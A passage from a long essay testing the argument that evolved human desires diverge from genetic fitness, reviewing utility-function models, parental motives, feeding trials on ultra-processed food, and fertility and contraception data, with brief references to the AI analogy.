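where π₁ is the share of time spent on the first food and p₁ is the chance of finding it at the chosen place. If those chances had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed the best places and the best shares of time, and the forager could have been an automaton. But herds move and trees stop bearing fruit, and only someone on the spot can see it. The best arrangement is then for the individual to have λ itself as a utility function, so that they want a balanced diet and work out for themselves how to get it. Their ancestors' lives settled how valuable each food is, and their own eyes tell them where it is today.

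An earlier paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001), adds learning. It uses a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and can find the best one only by playing them. A forager choosing between valleys faces much the same problem. Robson shows that individuals can adapt quickly to any pattern of payouts if their utility derives from the rate at which outcomes yield expected offspring. They need only this utility function and a simple rule of thumb, not beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does best under every pattern must produce the same choices as that utility function.

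Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, point out that foragers in Robson's setting who valued only descendants would face a small-sample problem, because they would have to judge each valley by the children it led to. Valuing offspring alone would work only for a creature that, unlike a human, had so many young and could follow their fates so quickly that luck averaged out.

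Samuelson and Swinkels's own model leaves out learning and consists of a single decision. An agent can accept an option, such as a meal, or reject it. Accepting leads to success (living long enough to reproduce) with probability p, and rejecting leads to success with probability q. The agent has only a noisy signal of each probability and has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Success is worth 1 to the agent and the act of eating is worth y, so if δ is the agent's estimate of p − q, the agent eats when

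y + δ > 0

An agent with y = 0 cares about success alone. The value of y that produces the most successful agents satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

This means that when the agent is exactly undecided, eating and going without should in fact be equally good on average. Caring about success alone is therefore best only if the two options really are equally good, on average, whenever the agent believes they are. The agent may be badly wrong about cases that are not close, because a small change in y would not alter those decisions.

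In one of their examples, the chance of success with the meal, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The chance of success without the meal is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of it is random, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent who cares only about success then succeeds 50% of the time, because it too often thinks it can do without the meal. The best value of y is 1/3. Liking food that much for its own sake raises the success rate to about 52.5%, nearly half of the way to the 55.6% possible with perfect information.

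Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust urges much more easily than knowledge, even though accurate beliefs would do better still. If some individuals like carrots slightly more than others do, those whose taste works out best will leave the most offspring, however complicated the chemistry. An inborn understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require a great many mutations that fit together. Likewise, a stronger sexual urge is a simple change, but selection would find it vastly harder to produce people born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and how that figure varies with a partner's age and health.

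The model implies that the strength of a desire reflects only the part of an act's contribution to fitness that people would otherwise misjudge. Courtship needs no pleasure of its own if people already enjoy sex and can see that courtship leads to it. If people's own estimates of an act's contribution are nearly worthless, the best urge may be one they can hardly resist, like the urge to cough.

This model also explains some inner conflicts that look like design faults. Many people can resist cashews in the pantry but not on the table. Our ancestors were often right when they judged a hunt too dangerous, because they had fresh local information. They were less reliable when they judged food plentiful enough to pass up a steak, because a famine could follow many good years. Selection may therefore have favoured feeling more temptation from food within reach than from food that still had to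 be caught. If so, weak willpower around snacks is not by itself evidence that desires are misfiring in a new environment, since our ancestors would have felt the same conflict.

The draft paper Rayo and Robson (2012), *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, derives how far desires should depart from a wish for offspring. Let x be an action, such as how much fat to eat, and suppose that offspring y fall off with the square of the distance between x and some unknown ideal. There are two estimates of the ideal. One of them, s, comes from evolutionary history, and the other, t, comes from what the individual can observe. The best action is a weighted average,

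x* = λs + (1 − λ)t

where λ (here a plain number, not the offspring rate above) is the share of the total precision that belongs to s. The individual knows t but not s. A utility function that nevertheless leads them to the best action is

U = y − [λ / (1 − λ)] (x − s)²

If s is 10, t is 6 and λ is 3/4, someone who wanted only offspring would choose 6. The added term, an appetite for amounts near 10, moves them to 9, the best choice given both estimates.

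In this model, valuing only offspring is best if λ is zero, meaning that ancestral experience adds nothing to what individuals can find out, or if individuals know both s and t. Rayo and Robson reject the idea that humans are born with such knowledge. They also consider a utility function that depends on every detail of what the individual observes, which would work too but would make the individual an automaton with no use for reasoning.

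The utility function U still includes offspring. Someone with this function wants both children and food, and will give up some expected children for more food. But because y depends on the action and the unknown ideal, functions with no direct concern for offspring can produce the same choices. As in the maze with red doors, a person who cared about offspring and one who didn't could have been equally successful in ancestral conditions. Rayo and Robson add that the mechanism may no longer be optimal under modern conditions, such as the availability of contraception.

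The best known of these models, from *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007), explains why people measure success against a moving standard. It assumes that the brain can produce only so much happiness and cannot tell two options apart if the happiness it expects from them is nearly the same. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, and a forager can choose between a tree that yields 100 fruits on average and one that yields 99, each with a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rose evenly from no fruit to 1,000 fruits, the trees would differ in expected happiness by 0.001, which the forager might not notice. If happiness jumped from 0 to 1 at 100 fruits, the difference would be about 0.04, forty times as large.

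The jump in happiness should come at the yield the forager can expect from the best available choice. Last season's harvest and the neighbours' harvests are evidence about that yield, so people come to judge their success against their own past and against other people. If the brain lacked either limit, no such moving standard would be needed. In Rayo and Becker's 2005 draft, the "output" that happiness tracks includes wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin. They assume that people value these things and do not ask when valuing offspring alone would be better. Still, wanting to do better than last year or than the neighbours is one step further from wanting descendants.

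All these models solve for the best possible utility function, which evolution may never reach, but the argument about food and sex requires only that these appetites did better than the alternatives. A more serious limitation is that none of the models includes an estimate of y or λ for any actual human desire. They therefore give good reasons to expect a gap between what people want and what selection favoured, but do not show how wide it is.

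### Which motive makes a good parent

People enjoy food and sex, but it is less obvious what they ultimately want when they look after someone else. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson ask which motive selection would be likely to give parents for looking after their children. They compare a parent who wants the child to do well for the child's own sake with a hedonist, who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. The hedonist also gets up at night to feed a crying baby, but only to feel better. Sober and Wilson judge such motives by whether they were available for selection to act on, how reliably they lead to parental care, and how much energy they require.

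A motive is available if it was there for selection to favour. Sober and Wilson think that if hedonistic parents could evolve, altruistic ones could too. A hedonistic parent who helps the baby in order to feel better must already be able to tell how the baby is doing, and wanting the baby to do well seems a small step from there.

Reliability is how dependably the motive leads to the right behaviour. The hedonist helps only if the baby's trouble distresses them and helping seems the best way to relieve that distress. If a walk outside would work just as well, the hedonist may do that instead. The altruist's help depends on fewer steps. A parent with both motives may be more reliable than a parent with only one, because one motive can work when the other fails. Sober and Wilson conclude that selection is unlikely to have made parents who care only about their own feelings.

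They expect neither motive to use noticeably more energy than the other, because both parents need a brain that can form beliefs about the baby and act on them.

Aiming directly at what selection rewards helps a creature only if it can tell how it is doing. A parent can hear a hungry baby at once and can hear when it stops crying. Nobody in the ancestral past could have counted copies of their genes, and nobody had the idea of doing so. A parent's desire to spread their genes therefore does badly on both reliability and availability, even though its goal is the closest of the three to what selection rewards.

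In their reliability argument, Sober and Wilson treat the hedonist's belief that "helping will make me feel better" as an ordinary belief, which a parent might lose through reasoning or bad experiences. The main objection, which Stich makes in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, is that this depends on how the mind is built. Some information may be isolated from ordinary reasoning, in what he calls sub-doxastic states. If the link between helping and feeling better is stored that way, experience won't remove it, and a hedonist may be as reliable a parent as an altruist.

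According to *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, a later reassessment, Stich also rejects, on their own terms, three of the four evolutionary arguments in Sober and Wilson's book. Another critic points out that Sober and Wilson dismiss psychologists' experiments on altruism as inconclusive, although their own argument relies on the same everyday assumptions about how beliefs and desires lead to action. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich argues that even if people are sometimes truly altruistic, evolution alone may not explain it.

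Whether parents want their children to thrive or want to feel good makes little difference to the second premise, because both desires differ from wanting to spread one's genes, as adoptive parents' love for their children shows. The distinction matters more in a new environment, where a drug could in principle satisfy a parent who wants only a certain feeling but not one who wants the child to thrive.

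### What genes can attach a reward to

Selection can change people's motives only by changing their genes, and genes begin to shape a brain before it has learned anything. This limits which goals selection can install. The human genome has about three billion letters, less than a gigabyte of data, while an adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so most of the detail in those connections has to come from growth and learning.

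Another difficulty, besides the shortage of space, is that which brain cells come to represent a learned concept, such as a grandchild or a debt, depends on experience and can differ between people. A gene therefore cannot specify in advance a connection from those cells to the brain's reward circuits. But it can specify a sensor for sugar on the tongue and connect it to reward, and it can do the same for warmth, touch, or a few simple patterns of sight and sound. The child then learns which things bring the reward and forms concepts of them along the way.

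*Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on conflicts between planning and instinct, gives the example of a hungry person taking a slice of cheese from the fridge. Evolution supplied the hunger, but no gene contains instructions for doing this. A hungry person who has learned about fridges can work out how to get the cheese.

Genes have some influence over more complicated learning. Rayo and Robson cite experiments with monkeys that had no inborn fear of snakes. The monkeys quickly became afraid after watching another monkey react to a snake with fear, but it was much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way. Some inherited feature of their brains must have made the fear of snakes easier to learn. So the genome has limited access to learned concepts, and the limit alone cannot prove that selection could not install a desire for something as abstract as descendants.

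### Was the concept of fitness simply missing?

A popular explanation is that our ancestors did not want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Selection can strengthen a motive only if some individuals already have it, act on it, do better as a result, and pass on whatever inclined them to it. No ancestor ever made plans to increase their inclusive fitness, so there was no such motive for selection to strengthen. Some writers find this encouraging, because AI systems do learn many of the concepts their developers care about.

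As Soares pointed out, most people who now have the concept of fitness have not adopted it as a goal. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a writer who wants children admits to not wanting to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. This doesn't refute the explanation, because biologists have had a theory of inclusive fitness only since the 1960s. Selection has had only two or three generations to respond, and hardly anybody has tried living by the theory.

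Our ancestors certainly had the concept of grandchildren, and the number of surviving grandchildren tracks fitness much more closely than sweetness or orgasm does. Yet people don't want as many grandchildren as possible, or treat food, comfort and friendship mainly as means to that end, as we should expect if lacking the concept of fitness were the only obstacle to wanting it. One critic of this explanation reports that two grandchildren are a nicer thought than none, but that a hundred would be worse than two, and that a love of books influences an ordinary day more than any thought of descendants. The critic suspects that a person who cared only about the number of grandchildren would have been fitter, certainly today and probably in the past.

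A defender can correctly answer that selection did instil some desire for grandchildren, since many older people want them badly and parents put enormous effort into their children's prospects. But people had the concept of grandchildren and the desire for them still remained one among many, so something other than a missing concept must have kept it from dominating the others.

Grandchildren arrive in small numbers, decades after the choices that led to them, so a person can learn almost nothing from their arrival about what to eat or whom to trust. In Samuelson and Swinkels's terms, a person who cared only about grandchildren would have needed accurate beliefs about how every close decision affected them. Our ancestors had no such beliefs, and planning decades ahead takes time and a good deal of intelligence. The critic is therefore probably wrong about the past, because a single-minded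 desire for grandchildren, with no appetites to correct a person's mistakes, would have been a handicap.

This does not explain why people don't also have a stronger desire for grandchildren. Part of the answer may be that it would have made little difference. Without reliable contraception, people who enjoyed sex and loved the babies that resulted would have had grandchildren without aiming for them. And so few people could ever have had a hundred grandchildren that selection had little chance to shape how anyone felt about the prospect.

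The desire for grandchildren may also have been useful but hard to reach by small genetic changes. Evolution modifies existing brains, and perhaps no mutation raised this desire without disturbing something else. We cannot tell by introspection whether the desire was hard to reach or redundant, but the two explanations have different implications for the present. If the desire was merely redundant, contraception has made it useful, and gene variants that strengthen people's wish for children should now be spreading. If such variants cannot easily arise, the gap between what people want and what selection favours may last much longer.

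## Food: appetite where calories are cheap

The argument's third premise is that desires that served fitness in the past lead people away from it in new environments. Appetite is the easiest of these desires to study, because experimenters can change the food they serve and weigh the leftovers. Popular versions of the argument most often go wrong when they discuss appetite, because they treat obesity as if it were the same as having fewer descendants.

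In 2022, 2.5 billion adults were overweight, including 890 million (16% of all adults) with obesity, according to the World Health Organization. The adult obesity rate has more than doubled since 1990. Overweight means a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 25 or more, and obesity means a BMI of 30 or more. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) reports that few people in the United States had obesity in the 1800s and that few people in foraging and traditional farming communities have it now.

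### What taste and fullness respond to

The tongue's sweet receptors respond to molecules that fit them. In wild foods these were nearly always sugars, so a sweet taste meant ripe fruit or honey. Fullness comes from other signals. The stomach wall responds to stretching, the gut releases hormones as nutrients reach it, and body fat releases leptin, a hormone that restrains appetite over weeks. The hormones take time to act, so the size of a meal depends heavily on how bulky the food is and how fast people eat it.

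Sweeteners provide a sweet taste with little or no energy. Sucralose, the example in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is about 600 times as sweet as table sugar. Refining, by contrast, removes water and fibre, so the same bulk of food holds more energy. A person who stops after 500 grams of food has eaten 530 kcal if the food holds 1.06 kcal per gram, and 980 kcal if it holds 1.96.

Ice cream, another favourite example in writing on AI, combines sugar with fat. Human milk does too, at about 7% sugar and 4% fat, and nearly all our ancestors lived on it as babies. A Brazilian medical association's *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity* is therefore not quite right to claim that no natural unprocessed food has this combination. Ice cream has roughly three times as much of each as human milk, and an adult can buy it at any hour.

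Diet soda is the clearest example of a taste that no longer indicates what it once did, but a poor example of lost fitness. A hungry forager who filled up on sucralose would do badly, but most people who drink diet soda have plenty of other food, and many choose it because it has no calories. Drinking it does not obviously lead them to have fewer children.

### Feeding trials

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, kept 10 men and 10 women on a hospital research ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. The participants ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are made industrially from refined ingredients and additives. On both diets, the researchers served participants about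 twice the calories they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

| | Ultra-processed diet | Unprocessed diet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy offered (kcal a day) | 5,435 | 5,436 |
| Share of that energy from protein | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Energy density of meals, without drinks (kcal per gram) | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Sugar eaten (grams a day) | 93 | 97 |
| Change in weight over two weeks (kg) | +0.9 | −0.9 |
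| Change in body fat (kg) | +0.4 | −0.3 |

People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, with a standard error of 106. Over two weeks that comes to about 7,100 kcal, the energy in a little less than a kilogram of body fat. The two weight changes add up to 1.8 kg. Part of that difference was probably water, because the participants also ate more salt, which makes people retain water.

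The details don't fit the usual story about a sweet tooth very well. Participants ate no more sugar on the fattening diet. The extra energy came from fat (230 kcal) and non-sugar carbohydrates (about 280 kcal). Participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant and reported similar hunger and fullness on both. Some researchers had supposed that people overeat ultra-processed food because it tastes unnaturally good, but *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing*, a later paper on the mechanism, notes that the trial did not confirm this.

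Energy density and eating speed seem to be better explanations. Hall and his team matched the diets for energy density only by dissolving fibre in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals. Drinks do little to fill people up, and without them the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more energy per gram than the unprocessed ones. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kcal a minute. Soft food takes less chewing, so people may have eaten more of it before they felt full. Bulk and chewing time were probably adequate guides to energy when most foods were watery and fibrous.

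*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, a reanalysis of the same meals, concludes, however, that people are sensitive to the calories in the energy-rich ones. Another reanalysis, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, suggests a role for "human nutritional intelligence". If these reanalyses are right, the old signals still work to some extent, and the 508 kcal measure how far they fall short on one menu.

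The menu seems to matter, because participants ate about the same amount on both diets on the one day a week they spent in a sealed chamber for metabolic measurements, when they were served separate meals. Intake on the ultra-processed diet was also falling by about 25 kcal each day. The gap between the diets was still 459 kcal a day in the final week, but two weeks are too short to show where it would have settled.

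Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial outside hospital, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. They gave 55 adults in England with overweight or obesity eight weeks of ultra-processed food and eight weeks of minimally processed food, in random order. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one, a difference of about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.87).

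These participants normally got two thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food, yet they lost weight on an ultra-processed diet once its composition improved. So how much people eat depends on what the food is like, and appetite isn't simply a desire for as many calories as possible. Pleasantness may play some part after all, because participants liked the flavours of the minimally processed diet less. Of the 12 people who withdrew, 10 did so while eating that diet and none while eating the ultra-processed one.

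Feeding trials are expensive and therefore small. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a 2026 review, reports about 10 to 55 participants per trial and durations from two days to eight weeks. The trials show that changing the food changes how much people eat, but they are too short to follow people as they become severely obese, which takes decades.

### Eating more or moving less

People in rich countries also sit more than foragers do. If inactivity were the main cause of obesity, appetite would explain much less of it. McGrosky's team, which included the anthropologist Herman Pontzer, compared energy use in 4,213 adults from 34 populations, ranging from Hadza hunter-gatherers in East Africa to Norwegians. They measured it with doubly labelled water, which contains rare isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen. The rates at which these isotopes leave the body show how much carbon dioxide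 a person produces, and therefore how much energy they use.

People in richer populations used more energy in total because they were bigger. After adjusting for body size, expenditure was only about 6% lower in the richest populations than in the poorest, and the difference was in energy used at rest, not in activity. Men in the richest group carried 12.5 percentage points more body fat than the hunter-gatherers. Yet among men, a difference in expenditure the size of the largest gap between economic groups was associated with a difference of only about one percentage point in body fat. McGrosky and colleagues conclude that lower expenditure explains at most a tenth of the extra fat, and that people in rich countries are fatter mainly because they eat and absorb more. In the 25 populations with dietary data, body fat was higher where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet.

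This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not measure what most of these people ate. They inferred it from energy expenditure and the participants' stable weights, and provisionally attributed to eating whatever expenditure did not explain. Comparing different populations at one time also can't establish causes. But the comparison agrees with the feeding trials, in which researchers changed the food and measured intake.

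### Whether selection tuned appetite

The argument also assumes that this appetite tracked fitness in the past. Theories of obesity disagree about that.

In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that some people carry "thrifty" genes. He argued that their ancestors lived through cycles of feast and famine, and that those who put on fat quickly when food was plentiful were more likely to survive when it was scarce. Where famine no longer occurs, their descendants keep the fat they gain. This would be an example of an appetite that selection shaped for one environment and that misfires in another.

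The biologist John Speakman has long disputed this account. He argues that famines were too rare, and killed mostly small children and the old, so they did little to favour adults who stored fat. He also objects that thrifty genes should have spread to everyone. In the earlier example, a variant with a 1% advantage went from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations, or some 23,000 years. Humans and their ancestors have had two million years. If famine had favoured thrifty genes throughout that time, everybody with enough food should be obese, yet many well-fed people stay slim for life.

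A defender can say that famine became a serious danger only with farming, perhaps 480 generations ago. In that case the same variant would have reached about half the population by now, which fits the variation among people much better. But this depends on the size of the advantage, and with an advantage of 0.1% the variant would have gone from 1% to only 1.6%. Defenders add that famine prevents births as well as causing deaths, and that women with more fat keep ovulating for longer when food runs short, so selection could have been strong even if few adults starved.

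Speakman's alternative is the "drifty gene" hypothesis. An animal that is too thin risks starvation, and one that is too fat is slower to escape predators, so selection keeps weight between a lower and an upper limit. Once early humans had weapons, fire and organised groups, predators killed few of them. Mutations that raised the upper limit no longer did much harm, so they spread or disappeared by chance. People today therefore inherit very different upper limits, but this had little effect until food became cheap.

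On this account, selection had stopped acting on how fat people could get long before modern high-calorie foods existed, so obesity does not come from a desire that served fitness and then stopped serving it. This would suggest that hill-climbing in general leaves to chance whatever its criterion doesn't affect. A system can go wrong in that way, but the argument from human desires describes a different failure.

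In their protein leverage hypothesis of 2005, the biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer proposed that appetite is more finely tuned, and that people eat until they have had a roughly fixed amount of protein. Suppose someone's target is 90 grams a day, which supplies about 360 kcal. If protein makes up 15.6% of the energy in their food, they stop at about 2,310 kcal. If it makes up 14%, they stop at about 2,570. Hall's two diets had these protein shares, and his participants' protein intake differed between them by no more than 2 kcal a day.

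Hall and colleagues calculate that protein leverage could explain at most about half of the additional eating. They also ask why people short of protein did not choose foods with more of it. Those people may have been unable to, because the ingredients in many ultra-processed foods come in fixed proportions. If the hypothesis is right, it supports the argument better than the sweet tooth does. A protein target would have kept energy intake about right while the mixture of foods stayed roughly constant, but it leads to overeating when manufacturers dilute the protein with cheap starch and fat. The hypothesis is also compatible with either genetic account, since it explains why whole populations eat more, not why some people gain more weight than their neighbours.

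### Weight, health and number of children

A heart attack at 65 is a disaster for the person who has it, but it barely changes how many children they leave. It reduces their fitness only if it leaves them less time to help with grandchildren. Selection can even favour a variant that causes disease in old age if it also leads people to have more children earlier in life, an effect biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. *Genetic loci associated with coronary artery disease harbor evidence of selection* reports signs of this effect in variants linked to heart disease. Its test for an effect on family size used 1,579 women from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Also using Framingham data, *Genetic links between post-reproductive lifespan and family size in Framingham* (Wang, Byars and Stearns, 2013) found that women with more children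 had slightly shorter lives. The correlation between family size and lifespan was −0.133 for women and −0.079 for men, so family size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in lifespan. Even so, one would expect a positive correlation if health and fitness were the same thing.

In Yudkowsky's illustration, chocolate lowers fitness because it leads to weight gain, then to fewer dates and fewer children. The Framingham data don't support this, since selection in that group favoured somewhat heavier women. In *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population* (2009), Byars, Ewbank and colleagues measured which inherited traits went with larger families among women in the study, and predicted that their descendants would become slightly shorter and stouter than they would without selection. Time magazine reported that the prediction was based on 2,238 women and amounted to about one extra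 kilogram by 2409. The researchers warned that cultural change could wipe out such a slow effect.

*Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans* (Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies that found selection for higher weight in women in industrial societies. In its own sample of more than 200,000 British women, a simple analysis suggested that the thinnest and the heaviest had fewer children, but this pattern reversed after adjusting for other traits. Body weight is correlated with education, income and the age at which people start a family, and pregnancy adds weight, so none of these results shows that being heavier causes a woman to have more children.

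*Associations between health behaviours, fertility and reproductive outcomes*, a large Norwegian study, finds a small effect in the other direction. Each additional point of BMI goes with 0.004 fewer children for women and 0.006 fewer for men. If the relationship is a straight line, a woman with a BMI of 35 has on average 0.04 fewer children than one with a BMI of 25. She also takes about 18 days longer to conceive. Her odds of needing infertility treatment are about 37% higher, and her odds of a miscarriage are about 8% higher.

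These figures may understate the effect of severe obesity, which can disrupt ovulation. A straight line would miss a steep fall among the heaviest people, and the study recruited families through pregnancies, so it leaves out people who never conceived. Appetite may well reduce fitness noticeably in the most severely obese people.

For most people the estimated loss is tiny by everyday standards, but 0.04 children out of two is 2%, and a variant that caused such a loss every generation would decline quickly on an evolutionary timescale. The attainment test asks whether people leave fewer descendants than they could have. Here it should compare a person who has an ancient appetite and a supermarket with someone who has the same supermarket and a better-calibrated appetite. A forager is the wrong comparison because cheap food also has benefits. McGrosky's team found that much of the additional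 energy in richer populations had gone into height and lean tissue, and better-fed children are less likely to die. The person with the better-calibrated appetite would probably live longer and, on the Norwegian estimates, have a few hundredths of a child more. Food is therefore good evidence that a desire can stop tracking nutrition when the environment changes, but outside severe obesity it is weak evidence that a desire works against fitness.

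## Sex, contraception and the number of children

Contraception might reduce the number of children most people have by several, while appetite for food probably reduces it by a few hundredths. This difference is why contraception is the standard example in the argument from human desires.

In 2024, the United Nations estimated the world's total fertility rate at about 2.25 births per woman, less than half its level in the early 1960s. This rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if birth rates at every age stayed the same. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that. In 2024, Sweden's rate was about 1.4 and South Korea's was 0.75. If South Korea's rate persisted, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before.

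People in rich countries could raise more children than they do. Whether having small families reduces their fitness depends on how many descendants they have in later generations.

### A decline older than the pill

Demographers distinguish two declines in fertility. In the first, mothers went from having more than five children to having fewer than three. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a Finnish study, dates this decline in most of Europe from the later nineteenth century to about 1970. The second began around 1970. Women postponed their first child from age 25 or earlier to about 30, and fertility in many countries fell below two children per woman.

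*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) reports that fertility began to fall measurably between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The decline began earlier in France, at the start of the nineteenth century, and later in much of Asia and Latin America, between 1965 and 1985.

The contraceptive pill came onto the market only in 1960. Before then, couples who kept their families small mostly relied on withdrawal, abstinence, condoms or abortion. A French couple in 1820 who practised withdrawal or abstinence gave up some sexual pleasure to avoid another child. They did this without a new invention or any change in lust, so an explanation of the first decline in birth rates has to explain why couples wanted smaller families. Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out this earlier history and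 say that people wanted sex and a new technology let them have it without the children.

### Whether small families pay off later

Biologists expect parents to face a trade-off between how many offspring they have and how much they can do for each. Suppose a parent has n children, and each of them goes on to have g(n) children. The number of grandchildren is

G = n × g(n)

Suppose each child of a parent with n children has, on average, g(n) = 3 − 0.3n children. A parent of two then has 4.8 grandchildren, a parent of five has 7.5, and a parent of eight has 4.8 again. Five is the best number, so someone who stops at five gives up no fitness. If g does not depend on n, every extra child adds the same number of grandchildren and no intermediate number is best. Two children yield more grandchildren than four only if each of the two has, on average, more than twice as many children as each of the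 four.

Such trade-offs existed in the past. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finnish women through their children and grandchildren, using registers that the law required the clergy to keep. In landless families, additional births brought diminishing returns because a smaller share of the children survived to adulthood. Landowning families did not show this pattern, presumably because they could feed all their children.

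Hillard Kaplan's team tested whether modern couples have small families because this maximises their number of grandchildren. The team interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993, and reported the results in 1995. Men from small families had more schooling and higher incomes, but they did not have more children of their own. The parents with the most children therefore had the most grandchildren.

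Two generations may be too few to measure the effect, because an advantage in wealth might build up and lead to more descendants only later, as several mathematical models suggest. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The researchers used Swedish registers to trace nearly all of these people's descendants up to the end of 2009, including some great-great-grandchildren. They also knew how many children the cohort's own parents had raised and what work the head of the household did.

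The later generations were still having children in 2009, so a simple count of descendants would have been misleading. Goodman and her colleagues therefore estimated each cohort member's fitness as

F = Σ rᵢvᵢ

For each living descendant i, v is the number of further children that person could expect to have, given their age, sex and existing family. Their relatedness to the cohort member, r, is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild. For example, a woman might have children who are past having any more, four grandchildren who can each expect one more child, and two great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. Her score would be 4 × 0.25 × 1 + 2 × 0.125 × 1.8 = 1.45.

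People from smaller families did better socially and economically. Those who had grown up in families of seven or more had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two, were much less likely to enter university, and earned less. Most of these differences were still detectable in their children and grandchildren, though they shrank with each generation. Family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the cohort members and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

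The cohort members' estimated fitness and their numbers of grandchildren and great-grandchildren all rose linearly with their number of children, even among the largest families. They had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximized their fitness. Their number of children alone accounted for 71% of the variation in estimated fitness, and their number of grandchildren for 94%. People who grew up in the largest families had slightly higher fitness than people from the smallest, even though more of their siblings had died young. In the equation above, g was flat or rising.

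This is the best evidence that people in a modern society fail the attainment test, though it comes from registers and not from an experiment that assigned couples a number of children. Parents who wanted a large family may have passed that wish on, through genes or by example, which would hide some of the reduction that having many siblings causes in a child's own fertility. But the full reduction would have to halve the size of each child's own family just to cancel a doubling in the number of children. The cohort also comes from one region of a country with a generous welfare state. Goodman and colleagues think the social advantages of a small family may be larger elsewhere, and they call for replication. Ulrich Mueller's study of US military personnel and German physicians (2001) had already reached a similar conclusion over two generations.

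Four generations of peace and plenty may be the wrong test of whether small families are adaptive. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* lists James Boone and Karen Kessler's model among the early attempts to show that low fertility could be adaptive in the long run. They proposed that status helps in rare crises, when high-ranking families survive and others starve. Swedish register data from 1915 to 2009 cannot rule this out, but the survival advantage would have to be large. If one lineage has three surviving children per couple in each generation and another has two, the first is about five times as large after four generations. Members of the smaller lineage would then have to survive a crisis at five times the rate of the larger one just to make the two equal in size.

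In the Swedish data, descendants of high-status families had their first child about a year later than descendants of low-status ones. By 2009 they had fewer great-great-grandchildren in the records, although the completed generations were about the same size. Starting early helps a lineage that is growing, but it makes a shrinking lineage shrink faster. If each generation is 0.9 times the size of the one before, a lineage with 25-year generations shrinks to 53% of its size in 150 years, and one with 30-year generations to 59%.

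### Status, sex and children

In 1986, the economist and demographer Daniel Vining argued that if people strive for wealth and rank because these once led to more children, high-status families should have more children than others. He observed that they did not in societies where fertility had fallen or was falling, and his challenge set off decades of evolutionary research (Liu and Lummaa 2013). *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reviews studies of how wealth relates to fertility. In small-scale societies, studies often find that wealthier people, especially men, have more children. Where people work for wages and buy what they need, many studies find no such advantage, or the reverse. In *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women past childbearing age, women of higher social position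 had fewer children.

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, tried to find where the link between status and number of children breaks. He asked French Canadian men about their sex lives as well as their children. Status had no correlation with the number of children. But Pérusse also used how often the men had sex to estimate how many children they might have fathered without contraception. Status explained up to 62% of the variation in this estimate, a correlation of nearly 0.8, which is remarkably high for data of this kind. He concluded that high-status men would have had many more children without contraception and monogamy.

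Some later researchers suspected that Pérusse's sample overrepresented well-educated and well-paid men. But Kanazawa, in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, found the same pattern in a large representative sample of Americans, in which wealthier men had more partners and more sex but no more children.

These two studies are the best support for the usual account of contraception, in which a motive that once led to children still leads to sex but no longer to conception. The estimate of what would have happened without contraception is less certain, because it assumes that the women would have agreed to just as much sex if every encounter had carried a risk of pregnancy. Status also still has some effect on family size. In Sweden, the sons of higher-status parents had somewhat more children than other men, largely because fewer of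 them remained childless.

### Four explanations of small families

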